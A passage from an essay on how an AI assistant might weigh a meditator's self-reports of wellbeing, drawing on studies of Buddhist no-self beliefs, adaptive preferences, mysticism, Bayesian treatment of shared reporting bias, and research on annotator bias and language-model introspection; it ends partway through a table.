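Doctrines about death allow a sharper test, because researchers can ask people whether they accept the doctrine and whether they feel what it is supposed to make them feel. Tibetan Buddhists hold that no self persists even from one moment to the next, and that people who understand this lose their reason to fear death. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) asked Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans about their beliefs about the self and their fear of death. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer most of the questions.

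| | Connectedness with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Takes comfort in there being no lasting self | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
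| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | As above | As above | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |

For connectedness, people rated how similar their personality, tastes, values and ambitions would be in a week, a year and five years, and the table shows the average of the three ratings. All 60 monastics who answered gave zero for five years. Since their three ratings averaged 6.1, their ratings for one week can't have averaged more than about 18. It is hard to believe that people partway through a long training expected to lose most of their tastes and ambitions within a week. They were probably answering from what Buddhism had taught them about the self, and their belief in a core self was indeed close to the scholars' ideal of 1.53.

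The scholars thought that a good Buddhist should score 2.23 for fear of self-annihilation, which the doctrine is meant to remove. The 300 monastics who answered these questions averaged 5.74, far above every other group. But on the full questionnaire, which also covers concerns such as the effect on one's family and punishment in the hereafter, they scored about the same as most of the other groups.

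The last column comes from a hypothetical choice. You have six months to live, and a single dose of medicine would give you six more. You can keep it or give it to a stranger with the same illness, who could gain anywhere from a month to more than five years. Nearly three-quarters of the monastics said they would keep it even when the stranger would gain more than five years. Buddhist writers have long held that people who recognize the self as an illusion become more generous, so the monastics departed from their doctrine here as well.

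Reports that depart from what a person's belief system teaches are informative. A monk who says there is no lasting self may be reciting, but nobody taught him to say he is terrified of losing it. If Ruth told her assistant that she had started to dread her evenings, the assistant would have more reason to change its estimate than if she reported another nine out of ten, because her tradition has a stock phrase for that rating but not for the dread.

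Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. People remember their pasts and imagine their futures from the inside, and this may create a sense of identity that argument can't remove. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which reflection can correct, from an innate belief that only prolonged meditation can remove.

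The 95% who said that the no-self doctrine reassures them were making a causal claim, and people can be wrong about what causes their feelings. But they could be right if the monastics would be even more frightened without the doctrine, or if the most frightened people are the most likely to turn to it. It is also unclear what ticking that item meant, since two-thirds of the Hindus ticked it too, although most Hindus believe in a lasting soul and those in this sample strongly agreed that they had a core self.

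The monastics may also have misread the scale. On the fear questions, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect", the opposite direction from the core-self questions, and the researchers reversed the answers before analysing them. If the monastics had read the scale backwards, their real average would be 8 − 5.74 = 2.26, almost exactly what the scholars prescribed. There is no evidence that they did, and lay Tibetans, who answered in the same language, did not show the same result. The medicine question, which had no scale to misread, also points to a strong concern with self-preservation. Still, a repeat of the study could easily settle this by reversing the scale.

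The sample came from one Buddhist tradition, mostly as it survives in exile, and the medicine was imaginary. A monastic might keep the medicine because he expects to do more good with six months than a random stranger would with five years. Most importantly for Ruth, none of the participants was a long-term meditator. The study shows that people can hold a doctrine firmly without having the feelings that are supposed to follow from it, but someone with 18,000 hours of practice might have them.

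### Does practice quiet the ego?

Many teachers of yoga and meditation also promise that practice makes people less self-absorbed. Jochen Gebauer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*. They followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks, and compared their self-descriptions just after practising with those from other times. After practice, participants were more likely to rate themselves above the average participant and to agree with grand statements about their own goodness.

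One student may really be kinder than the average member of her class, but the whole class can't be, so a rise in everyone's self-rating is at least partly a rise in bias. Gebauer and colleagues attribute this bias to people's familiar tendency to see any skill they practise as central to who they are, and to overrate themselves on whatever is central. A cellist overrates her playing for this reason, and a meditator may overrate her freedom from self-importance.

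The higher self-regard also partly explained why people felt better after practising. If that is right, their reports of feeling better could be accurate even though their explanation, that the ego had gone quiet, was nearly the opposite of the truth. The participants were ordinary students and meditators observed over weeks, so the result may not extend to people who have spent decades in a monastery. Still, it gives Ruth's assistant a reason to be more sceptical of "I'm much less caught up in myself than I was" than of "I feel good tonight".

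### Widows and widowers in Bengal

Other people, like contemplatives, learn what they ought to feel. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen discusses a health survey from the area around Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health. Only about 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. None of the widows chose "indifferent", which is the vaguer description and depends more on how well a person thinks she is entitled to feel.

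Sen's explanation is that the women had come to accept hardship as normal. They shared beliefs about what a widow could expect and whether her health was worth mentioning, and those beliefs influenced their answers much as a religious doctrine might. The widows' standard for "ill" had probably changed, though some may have kept quiet about illness they recognised. Ruth's pain rating could have fallen in either of these ways.

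In a 2002 article, Sen described the same pattern between Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest and had the best schooling, but reported by far the most illness. People in Bihar had short lives and poor medical care, but reported very little. Allocating doctors by reported illness would have sent them to Kerala when Bihar needed them more. But the problem does not affect every comparison. S. V. Subramanian and colleagues (2009) found that within India, poorer and less educated people generally reported worse health, as expected if their answers tracked illness reasonably well.

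Beliefs about one's place can also change what a person wants. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people have fitted, usually without noticing, to what they can get. A widow who no longer wants a second meal may accurately report that she is content. Whether her report is good evidence of her welfare depends on the theory of welfare. Adapting has made her better off if welfare is pleasant feeling or satisfied desire, but if it includes being well fed, she is as badly off as before.

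Ruth has also stopped wanting a second meal, though her fridge is full. Elster distinguishes the fox's kind of adjustment from deliberate efforts to reshape one's desires, such as those Stoics and Buddhists recommend, and he thinks far better of the deliberate efforts. Ruth set out to want less, which is a reason to respect the result, but it doesn't settle whether she has lost her craving or her appetite.

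The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to misuse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), objects to using it to dismiss disabled people who say their lives go well. If the only evidence that someone has adapted to a bad situation is that she sounds happier than an outsider expects, the outsider has assumed what he needed to show. Sen had other grounds for thinking widows were badly off. To discount Ruth's contentment, an assistant likewise needs evidence beyond its surprise that anyone could be happy on one meal a day. Her lost sleep is a better candidate than her unusual beliefs.

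### Does doctrine form the experience or only its description?

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about how deep the influence of doctrine goes. In *Mysticism and Philosophy* (1960), Walter Stace maintained that mystics everywhere have much the same experience but interpret it differently. The experience centres on an awareness of unity, which usually brings peace and a conviction that it is real. A Christian calls this union with God and a Hindu calls it the identity of the soul with the absolute, just as one person might call a light in the sky a star and another might call it an aeroplane.

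In his 1978 essay *Language, Epistemology, and Mysticism*, Steven Katz argued that no experience is unmediated. In his view, years of study, ritual and expectation shape what a Hindu mystic is able to experience, so the mystic has a Hindu experience rather than a neutral one that he later describes in Hindu terms. Katz's evidence was that mystics from different traditions describe quite different things. Jewish mystics, for instance, generally spoke of cleaving to God but didn't claim to become one with him.

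If Stace is right, a system that learns from such reports could in principle translate them between traditions and pool them. It can't do so if Katz is right, because Ruth's peace may be something that nobody could reach without her beliefs.

Reports alone can't decide between Katz and Stace. Katz infers different experiences from different descriptions, but Stace expects descriptions to differ even when the experience is the same. Stace finds a common experience by setting aside whatever he classes as interpretation, and Katz can reply that he has set aside half the experience. The same difficulty arises with Ruth's pain threshold, where a change in the sensation and a change in the standard produce identical answers. Martin writes that participants' techniques and beliefs seemed to affect which parts of his continuum they experienced, "or at least what they chose to report", and his interviews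 can't show whether the experiences differed or only the reports.

Martin found that people in different traditions gave similar accounts once he asked about thought, emotion and memory instead of God or emptiness. Some similarity was bound to appear because he had initially used Stace's criteria to select participants, which weakens the finding as support for Stace. He also spent the first half-hour or more of each interview adjusting to the participant's vocabulary, which helps understanding but can lead an interviewer to hear what he expects.

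The reports of participants who had no tradition to explain the change are more telling. These participants often concluded that they had developed a mental disorder, because the world suddenly seemed so different. Many saw clinicians, who often said that their descriptions resembled depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves, except that the experience was positive. These people can't have produced the change by following a teaching about it. Doctrine may have more effect on how people judge the change than on whether it happens, since a Buddhist community would welcome as awakening what sent these participants to a doctor. But they gave their accounts years later, after joining a community that accepted them as enlightened, and may have altered them to fit that view.

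Robert Sharf, a historian of Buddhism, doubts that such reports always refer to a particular experience. In *Buddhist Modernism and the Rhetoric of Meditative Experience* (1995), he argues that the emphasis on personal experience is largely modern, and that many classic accounts of the stages of meditation were scholars' prescriptions, based little on anyone's recollection. Living teachers disagree about which state a given term names, and they tend to settle the matter by appealing to scripture or lineage. So claiming an attainment can partly be a way of claiming authority. The Theravada teacher who declared that another man's condition was a jhana fits this description fairly well, though he eventually changed his mind because of what people told him.

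Sharf's point applies to some of Ruth's words more than others. "I've seen through the self" could well be a way of placing herself within her tradition. "I slept badly and I don't mind" is harder to read as an attempt to gain status. An assistant can learn more about her experience by asking for more statements like the second one.

The largest recent collection of reports is in the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024), which draws on an online survey about "pure awareness", a state in which people are conscious of being conscious and perhaps of nothing else. The survey collected usable answers from 1,403 people and 841 usable written descriptions. More than three-quarters of the respondents meditated regularly, and close to half called themselves spiritual but not religious or not affiliated. Metzinger concludes that the experiences probably share a common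 core across cultures, but he doesn't think it has a sharp definition. He compares the experiences to members of a family, who resemble one another without all sharing any single feature.

He acknowledges that many respondents will have had their own theories of pure awareness, which influence their reports, and regards the size and variety of the sample, drawn from 57 countries, as a partial remedy. But a large, varied sample does little to correct for influences that all the respondents shared, including the survey's own instructions, which told them what sort of state to describe. People who had never experienced anything like it had little reason to reply. Every description also relies on memory, because a person absorbed in pure awareness can't report it without ending it.

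A better test would separate the doctrine from the practice. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and teach them all the same exercise, telling one group that it leads to union, another that it leads to emptiness, and the third nothing about where it leads. If all three later described the same changes in sleep, thought and mood, doctrine would seem to affect mainly the vocabulary. If the groups differed on measures that people are unlikely to adjust deliberately, such as the regularity of their response times, doctrine would seem to affect more than vocabulary.

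### From "it felt true" to "it is true"

Ruth's remark that a quiet mind sees there is no self goes beyond describing her experience. The usual mistake here is to treat a state as knowledge because it feels like knowing, which Metzinger and the philosopher Jennifer Windt call the "E-fallacy" (E for "epistemic"). Ruth may still be right that there is no lasting self, as the philosopher Derek Parfit came to think by argument alone. But she would need an argument too, because Martin's Christians had the same feeling of knowing about God.

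The inference from experience to truth now appears in proposals for designing AI. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) want developers to build four Buddhist-inspired principles into AI systems. Here, mindfulness means that a system monitors its own processes for bad aims, emptiness means that it holds every goal and belief as provisional, non-duality means that it draws no hard line between itself and others, and boundless care means that it tries to relieve all suffering. Laukkonen and colleagues say they chose these principles because they "track the nature of 'reality'" rather than lay down moral rules, and they hope that good conduct will follow from seeing reality correctly.

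To test the idea, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, 100 potentially harmful requests from a safety benchmark, with and without instructions based on the principles. Replies averaged 59.4 out of 100 without the instructions and 74.7 with all four principles combined. With the emptiness instructions alone, the average was 64.7, too close to the score without instructions to distinguish the difference from chance.

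GPT-4o also did the grading. Its instructions gave 40% of the weight to depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance, so a prompt asking for compassion was likely to score well even if the replies were no safer. A rise of about 38 points on these criteria alone would be enough to produce the whole 15.3-point gain (15.3 / 0.4). Another version of the prompt, made up largely of ordinary questions about bias, possible harm and the limits of the model's knowledge, achieved more than half of the gain, with a score of 68.9.

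Even a flawless test of this kind would only measure how a model behaves when given certain sentences. It would not show that the meditators behind those sentences described their experience accurately, or that the world is as it seemed to them, because a false statement in the prompt might also improve the model's behavior.

Some of the principles don't need the meditators' support. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that an AI system's picture of the world is an approximation that depends on its training, so it makes sense for the system to hold that picture loosely. An engineer who has never meditated could accept this. Non-duality is harder to defend without relying on the meditators. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that a system which sees no fundamental boundary between itself and others has less reason to exploit them, but they concede that contemplative insights do not guarantee moral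 behaviour and that people can misuse them. They also note that evidence that experiences of non-duality make people kinder is limited. The monastics who kept the medicine are a reason for caution about the related hope that denying the self makes people generous.

They recognise the worry that developers might impose a single metaphysical system on everyone, and call for work on other traditions, from Stoicism to Christianity. In value learning, an assistant with such a system could also share the bias it needs to detect. If it already accepted Ruth's doctrine, it would find "there's no self to be troubled" entirely reasonable, and might take six weeks of short nights as a stage on the path.

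Ruth's last claim, that everyone would be happier if they meditated for two hours a day, doesn't follow even if she is right about her peace and about the self. The meditators she knows are mostly people who found it worked well enough to continue, and a fair trial would have to keep surveying people after they quit.

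## How to calculate the weight of a report

Suppose the assistant asks a hundred members of Ruth's meditation community how much better off they are since they took up the practice. On a scale where 0 means no change, their answers average +2. They all learned from the same teachers, and the people who gave up have left the community. The +2 is some evidence that the practice helps people, but the assistant needs a way to decide how much of it to believe.

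### One report and a hundred reports

Each report R can be treated as the sum of three parts:

R = θ + b + e

Here θ (theta) is the true effect of the practice on welfare, b is a bias that everyone in the community shares, and e is the individual's own error, such as a passing mood or a careless choice of number. The assistant sees only R. Before it hears any reports, it has a prior, a view of which effects are plausible. Its best guess for θ is 0, and the variance s² expresses how far from 0 it would expect the truth to lie. The variances τ² and σ² do the same for the shared bias and the individual error. If all three parts follow bell curves and are independent of one another, the best estimate of θ is the average of the n reports multiplied by a weight:

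weight = s² / (s² + τ² + σ²/n)

This has the same form as the reliability formula for happiness surveys, with the errors split into two kinds. Asking more people shrinks σ²/n towards zero but does not change τ².

Let s = 1, τ = 1 and σ = 2. Like all the inputs used with this model, these are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much bias Ruth's tradition adds to a rating. The table compares an assistant that allows for the shared bias with one that ignores it.

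| Number of reports | Weight, allowing for b | Weight, ignoring b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | 0.996 |

With one report, the two assistants almost agree. With a hundred, the careful assistant multiplies +2 by 0.49 and estimates an effect of 0.98, while the careless assistant estimates 1.92. The careless assistant is also badly overconfident, because it expects its estimates to be off by about 0.2 when they are typically off by about 1. The careful assistant's weight never exceeds 0.50, however many reports it receives.

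The formula also applies to a hundred evenings of ratings from Ruth alone. Then b covers whatever biases all her answers, including her habits with the scale, and e covers what changes from one evening to the next.

In the calculation so far, the bias was as likely to lower the ratings as to raise them, but a doctrine that promises peace probably raises them. If the assistant thinks the doctrine adds 1 point on average, it should subtract that point before applying the weight, which halves its estimate from 0.98 to 0.49.

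### How many independent reports a community is worth

A more intuitive way to express the loss is to ask how many independent reports would carry as much information. The formula for this effective sample size, which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, apply to AI systems used as judges, is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between two reporters' errors. In Ruth's community the shared bias makes up 1 of the 5 units of error variance in a report, so ρ is 0.2. A hundred reports are then worth 100/20.8, or about 4.8 independent ones. Even a million would be worth no more than five.

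Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation close to this one. They gave 1,133 pairs of replies with trusted answers to ten AI judges, made from five language models with two styles of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges would. Three stronger models from different companies were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. People aren't language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that several expert meditators from one lineage are independent witnesses.

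For human annotators, the correlation between errors is unknown. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, would provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. They stress that this is an illustration. They also distinguish this loss of information from a shift in the average judgement. If stressful working conditions made 20% of judgements 15 percentage points more favourable to a certain kind of reply, the average would move by 3 percentage points whether or not the annotators' errors were correlated.

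Asking different people helps more than asking more people. Suppose the assistant collects twenty reports from each of five communities whose biases are independent. There are still a hundred reports, but now the biases partly cancel, and the weight becomes

1 / (1 + 1/5 + 4/100) = 0.81

The biases of five meditation communities probably aren't fully independent, though. Their members have all spent a lot of time meditating and would like to think it was worthwhile. If half of the variance in the bias is common to all five, the weight drops to 0.61. Adding gardeners or choir singers wouldn't fix this, because they would be reporting on a different activity.

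The assistant can use the same arithmetic to decide whom to ask next. After a hundred reports from Ruth's community, one more from there reduces the variance of the estimate by about 0.02%, while one from an unrelated community reduces it by about 9%.

### Adding a contrary measure

Now suppose the assistant obtains an observer's measure of the same effect, perhaps from partners who don't meditate and who describe how the members have seemed at home. On average the partners see no change. Their measure has a mean of 0 and an error variance of 1, and its errors are unrelated to the community's bias. To combine the evidence, the assistant divides each value by its variance, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the weights. The hundred reports have an error variance of 1 + 4/100 = 1.04, and the prior counts as one more piece of evidence at 0:

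estimate = (2/1.04 + 0/1 + 0/1) / (1/1.04 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 0.65

The assistant's estimate falls from 0.98 to 0.65, and its estimate of the community's bias rises from 0.98 to 1.30. An assistant that ignored the bias would lower its estimate only slightly, from 1.92 to 1.85, because it would treat the evidence as a hundred independent reports against one.

An estimate of 0.65 is a compromise and may be too high or too low. The members could be calmer than their partners can see. The calculation also depends on how independent the partners are. If half of them attend the same evening talks, their measure shares some of the bias it is supposed to correct, and it should move the estimate less when it agrees with the members.

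### Why reports cannot reveal their own shared bias

The assistant can learn the sum θ + b by averaging a large number of reports, but not how much of the sum is θ and how much is b. A true effect of 2 with no bias produces the same reports as no effect with a bias of 2, or an effect of 3 in a community that understates it by 1. The ceiling of 0.50 therefore came from the decision to set s and τ equal. The ceiling would be 0.80 if the standard deviation of the bias were half as large, and 0.20 if it were twice as large. The assistant can estimate σ, but not τ, from the spread of answers within the community. It can learn something about τ from differences between communities, but only if the practice works equally well in each of them.

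Watching what people do has the same limitation. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among several options, notes whether each attempt succeeded, and learns from the results. Some people misperceive a fixed share of the outcomes. Suppose that 40% of Ruth's sittings go well and that she counts half of the bad ones as good. She will experience 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%, as good. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices would follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone who perceives every outcome correctly and whose sittings go well 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guessing which of the two she is, no matter how long the record is.

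Biechy and colleagues also show a way to detect confirmation bias, which makes people discount bad outcomes more heavily the more they already believe in an option. If an observer makes the option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up and a strongly biased one carries on. The assistant shouldn't sabotage Ruth's meditation, but it could learn something similar if roadworks outside her window disrupted it for a fortnight. The test may not work for a fixed bias, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could reveal a confirmation bias.

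### Anchors

The assistant needs an anchor to calibrate the reports against so that it can separate the effect from the bias. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one on Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. Clicks and replies were plentiful there, but nobody knew how well each indicated whether users valued what they saw. Their anchor was a button marked "See less often", and they assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the item.

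An invented, simplified example shows how one such assumption lets us estimate how often people value the notifications they open. Suppose people receive 1,000 notifications, value 500 of them and open 500. They press "See less often" on 50, of which they had opened 20, or 40%. If those 50 are typical of the 500 that people didn't value, people opened 40% of those 500, or 200. The other 300 they opened must be ones they valued. So there is a 60% chance that a person valued a notification they opened, even though nobody directly reported valuing one.

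The weak point is the word "typical", because people often open something before deciding that they don't want to see more of it. If they had opened 35 of the 50, the same calculation would attribute 350 openings to unvalued notifications, and the chance of value would appear to be only 30%. Milli and colleagues had this problem with real data. When their model left out the link between opening a notification and pressing the button, opening a notification gave a 0.32 probability of value, lower than the 0.50 they had assumed at the outset. With the link included, opening gave 0.65 and replying gave 0.93.

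"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" sets three conditions for an anchor. It must be more likely under one value of the hidden quantity than the other, whatever else the person has done. It must not cause the other behaviour in the model. And once a person has used it, her earlier behaviour should add no further information about value. The last condition applies only to people who press the button, so it doesn't settle what not pressing it means. Twitter's "Favorite" button may be a poor positive anchor, because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

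For Ruth, a good candidate is the remark that she dreads her evenings, since her tradition has no stock phrase for that. The assistant could assume that she isn't at peace when she says it, then look at how she slept, wrote and rated her mood around those days. As with the Twitter button, the inference works in only one direction, because she may be unhappy and never mention dread.

Milli and colleagues point out that the choice of anchor helps define "value", so choosing an anchor is partly deciding what to measure. An assistant anchored to Ruth's sleep would learn how her words relate to rest, and could then mistake rest for welfare.

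If the assistant can compare the community's ratings with a trustworthy anchor for a while, it can estimate their bias, b, and subtract it from future ratings. If the bias is fully known, the weight of a hundred reports rises from 0.49 to 0.96. This only works if the bias stays the same when the question changes.

### Questions with known answers

Another way to learn about a reporter is to ask questions whose answers can be checked. Perez and Long propose this for AI systems, whose statements about their own feelings may merely imitate human writing. Developers would train a model on questions about itself whose answers they know, such as whether it can access the internet or how accurately it answers questions on a certain topic. They would then test it on whole categories of questions left out of training. If it did well on categories quite unlike those in its training, they would have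 some reason to take its answers about pain or desire more seriously.

A model might also answer correctly from general knowledge, without examining itself. Perez and Long therefore suggest a control model, trained on similar questions about the outside world. For example, one model would learn to state its own average accuracy on school maths questions, and the control would learn to state the average accuracy on such questions in general. Any difference between their later answers about feelings would show what the training in self-knowledge had added. The control model serves the same purpose as the outsider in Nisbett and Wilson's test.

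In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tried the first steps. They trained two OpenAI models on the choices of 100 invented characters, each with random preferences among homes, holidays or other goods. The training examples never stated the preferences. When asked how heavily they weighed each feature, the models gave answers that correlated with their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The researchers then trained the models on correct answers for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they had before the experiment. But the training only had to generalize from one set of preferences to another, and generalizing to questions about pain would be a much larger step.

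Ruth's assistant could do the same by asking her how long she slept, then showing her what the watch recorded. Suppose her answers are accurate to within ten minutes for a month. Whether this is evidence that her reports of peace are also accurate depends on how she produces the two kinds of answer.

Accuracy on checkable answers carries over to uncheckable ones when the same process produces both. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for such a process inside language models. They compared two stages in the training of one model. Its choices closely followed the intended preferences at both stages, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.92, but the correlation between its choices and its descriptions of them was only 0.25 at the earlier stage and 0.83 at the later one. Nobody could therefore tell from good choices alone whether the model described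 itself well. In further models built on these two stages, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting when the reports were accurate. The measure of overlap averaged 0.34 for accurate models and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Nobody can make an equivalent comparison inside Ruth's head with any precision.

Accurate answers to checkable questions don't support a person's other reports of experience if those answers came from a source other than introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which language models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well, so the models need not have used introspection. When Singh and colleagues broke the connection between the labels and the meaning of the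 text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always naming the most common label. Ruth can likewise work out how long she slept by remembering when she turned off the light and looking at the clock, so a correct answer wouldn't show that she reports her experiences accurately.

The bias, as well as the skill, has to carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Her teachers have no view on whether she slept six hours or seven last Tuesday, so her answer is little evidence of how she reports on matters where they do have one. Suppose that, in the model, the assistant measures the community's bias on a checkable question exactly and uses it to correct the answers to an uncheckable one. If the two biases have a correlation of r, the correction leaves a bias variance of τ²(1 − r²), and the weight of a hundred reports changes as follows.

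| Correlation between the two biases | Weight of a hundred reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.96 |

A moderate correlation helps surprisingly little, so the assistant should pick checkable questions on which the doctrine predicts an answer. If Ruth's tradition teaches that practitioners need less sleep, she could predict how she will do on a reaction test after a short night. If it teaches that a trained mind doesn't wander, she could rate how steady her attention was during a task that records her response times. Correct answers that contradict the doctrine's predictions would be a good reason to trust her more. If she consistently errs in the direction the doctrine predicts, the assistant should give less weight to her other reports on subjects it covers, but can leave the weight of her reports of knee pain on a hard floor mostly unchanged.

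### Expectation that belongs in the effect

The calculations so far treat everything the community's teaching adds to a rating as error. But if Ruth feels calm because she expects to, that calm belongs in θ. The teaching's effect belongs in b only when it changes her answer, or her standard for words like "peaceful", without changing what she feels.

Moving part of the variance from one term to the other can change the weight a good deal. Suppose half of the variance assigned to b comes from expectations that change experience. Then s² rises from 1 to 1.5, τ² falls from 1 to 0.5, and the weight of a hundred reports becomes

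1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.04) = 0.74

The reports are the same as before. An assistant that counts every effect of expectation as bias would give them a weight of 0.49 and underestimate how well its users are doing.

How much of the expectation effect to count also depends on whom the estimate is for. In a hypothetical trial, the real practice raises ratings by 2, and a sham practice taught with equal conviction raises them by 1.2. If we ignore chance and natural changes, the technique itself accounts for 0.8. People who do the real practice and believe in it gain between 0.8 and 2, depending on how much of the 1.2 they actually feel. For a sceptical stranger who asks the assistant whether to take up meditation, 0.8 is the better starting point. Ruth's reports therefore deserve more weight as evidence about Ruth than about the stranger.

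### What existing methods assume

Designers of learning systems already have a general method into which such weights could fit. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed them. When a person switches a robot off, the alternative was to let it continue. The chance of a given choice is

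P(choice) = e^(β × value of the choice) / sum of e^(β × value) over all the options

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. β has the same role as in the study of rented homes, where it stood for how consistently people followed their values. Each type of feedback can have its own β, so a system could give Ruth's ratings of the moment a higher β than her explanations.

For a spoken report, the system also has to specify what else she could have said. If people in her community only choose between "peaceful" and "very peaceful", then by "peaceful" she may mean that the evening was poor.

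Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the signals are independent once the true value is known. Reports from a hundred people with the same teacher don't meet that condition. Lowering β doesn't fix this, because β describes random error. In the model used here, an assistant could treat each report as very noisy by assigning all 5 units of error variance to the individual. It would then rightly give one report a weight of 0.17, but it would still give a hundred reports a combined weight of 0.95.

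We therefore need to know how wrong a learner's picture of people can be before its conclusions become useless. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, in the worst case, a person whose behaviour differs very slightly from the assumed model can lead the learner to a badly wrong conclusion about what she values. Their proof constructs this case by altering her behaviour at exactly the points the learner observes, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They also prove that, under a mild assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the average difference between the assumed and the real behaviour. The assumption is roughly that as an outcome becomes more valuable to a person, an action that has become less attractive to her doesn't become attractive again.

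Hong and colleagues also tested this with 10 people who steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how people played, the learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved, with no sudden failures.

That is good news for anyone working on better models of human error, but Hong and colleagues assume that with a correct model of the person, the data would be enough to determine a single answer. Ruth's community doesn't meet that condition. Its members share a bias of unknown size, so the assistant can have exactly the right model, R = θ + b + e, and still be unable to tell θ from b.

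The kind of error a learner assumes also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. A short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because she didn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A learner that assumes she chooses well with occasional slips will conclude that the two rewards are about equally good. A learner makes the same type of mistake when it treats a community's doctrine as random noise.

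Several recent methods that try to model the errors of particular judges or annotators are better at removing individual biases than shared ones. *BA-DPO* (2026) gives a short proof of why. It splits each annotator's bias into the group's average bias and that person's deviation from it. A chatbot trained on the annotators' choices without their identities can't reproduce the deviations, but it can absorb the average bias as if it were part of what makes a reply good. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) estimates how closely each judge follows the consensus and where each departs from it. But if everyone in Ruth's community overstates their peace, the consensus will include that overstatement.

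*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shared errors directly by looking for hidden factors that make many AI judges' scores rise and fall together. The method cut errors by up to 26.8% on a range of benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues normally assume that the strongest shared factor is quality and the others are biases, such as a liking for long answers. Among Ruth's fellow meditators, however, the strongest shared factor could well be the doctrine. When the assumption is doubtful, they offer the alternative of using a small set of human-rated examples, which again serves as an anchor. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses anchor data, to make a reward model identifiable when people's preferences differ.

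When no anchor is available, a system can at least keep both explanations for agreement open. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method that treats agreement among annotators as possible evidence of both a correct label and a common bias. The method updates both possibilities as judgements arrive and uses them to decide whether another review is worthwhile. Ruth's assistant could do much the same with its hundred reports, and stop surveying her community long before it had collected them all.

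To estimate these errors, researchers need to see how groups of people differ, which requires several people's judgements of the same item and a record of who made each one. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that even these basic datasets are scarce. Two well-known collections were unsuitable for its analysis because PRISM assigns each conversation to a single participant and HelpSteer2 publishes only combined scores. In a third, MultiPref, two screened experts judged every item and disagreed about half the time.

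Removing unreliable people isn't a promising shortcut either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently annotators judged similar cases and found a continuous range with no separate cluster of bad annotators, so weights suit the data better than a cut-off. But consistency concerns e, and the most consistent person in Ruth's community may be the one who knows the doctrine best.

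### Weights for the five kinds of report

No study has measured τ and σ for all five of Ruth's statements, so the weights in the table are judgements about how they rank. The weights apply to one report from her, before any of the checks.

| Kind of report | Likely errors | Best check | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present feeling | She misses a mood that built up slowly, uses a label she was taught, or rates generously | Brief questions at random times, with calibration of how she uses the scale | Highest, especially for strong pain; medium for a diffuse mood |
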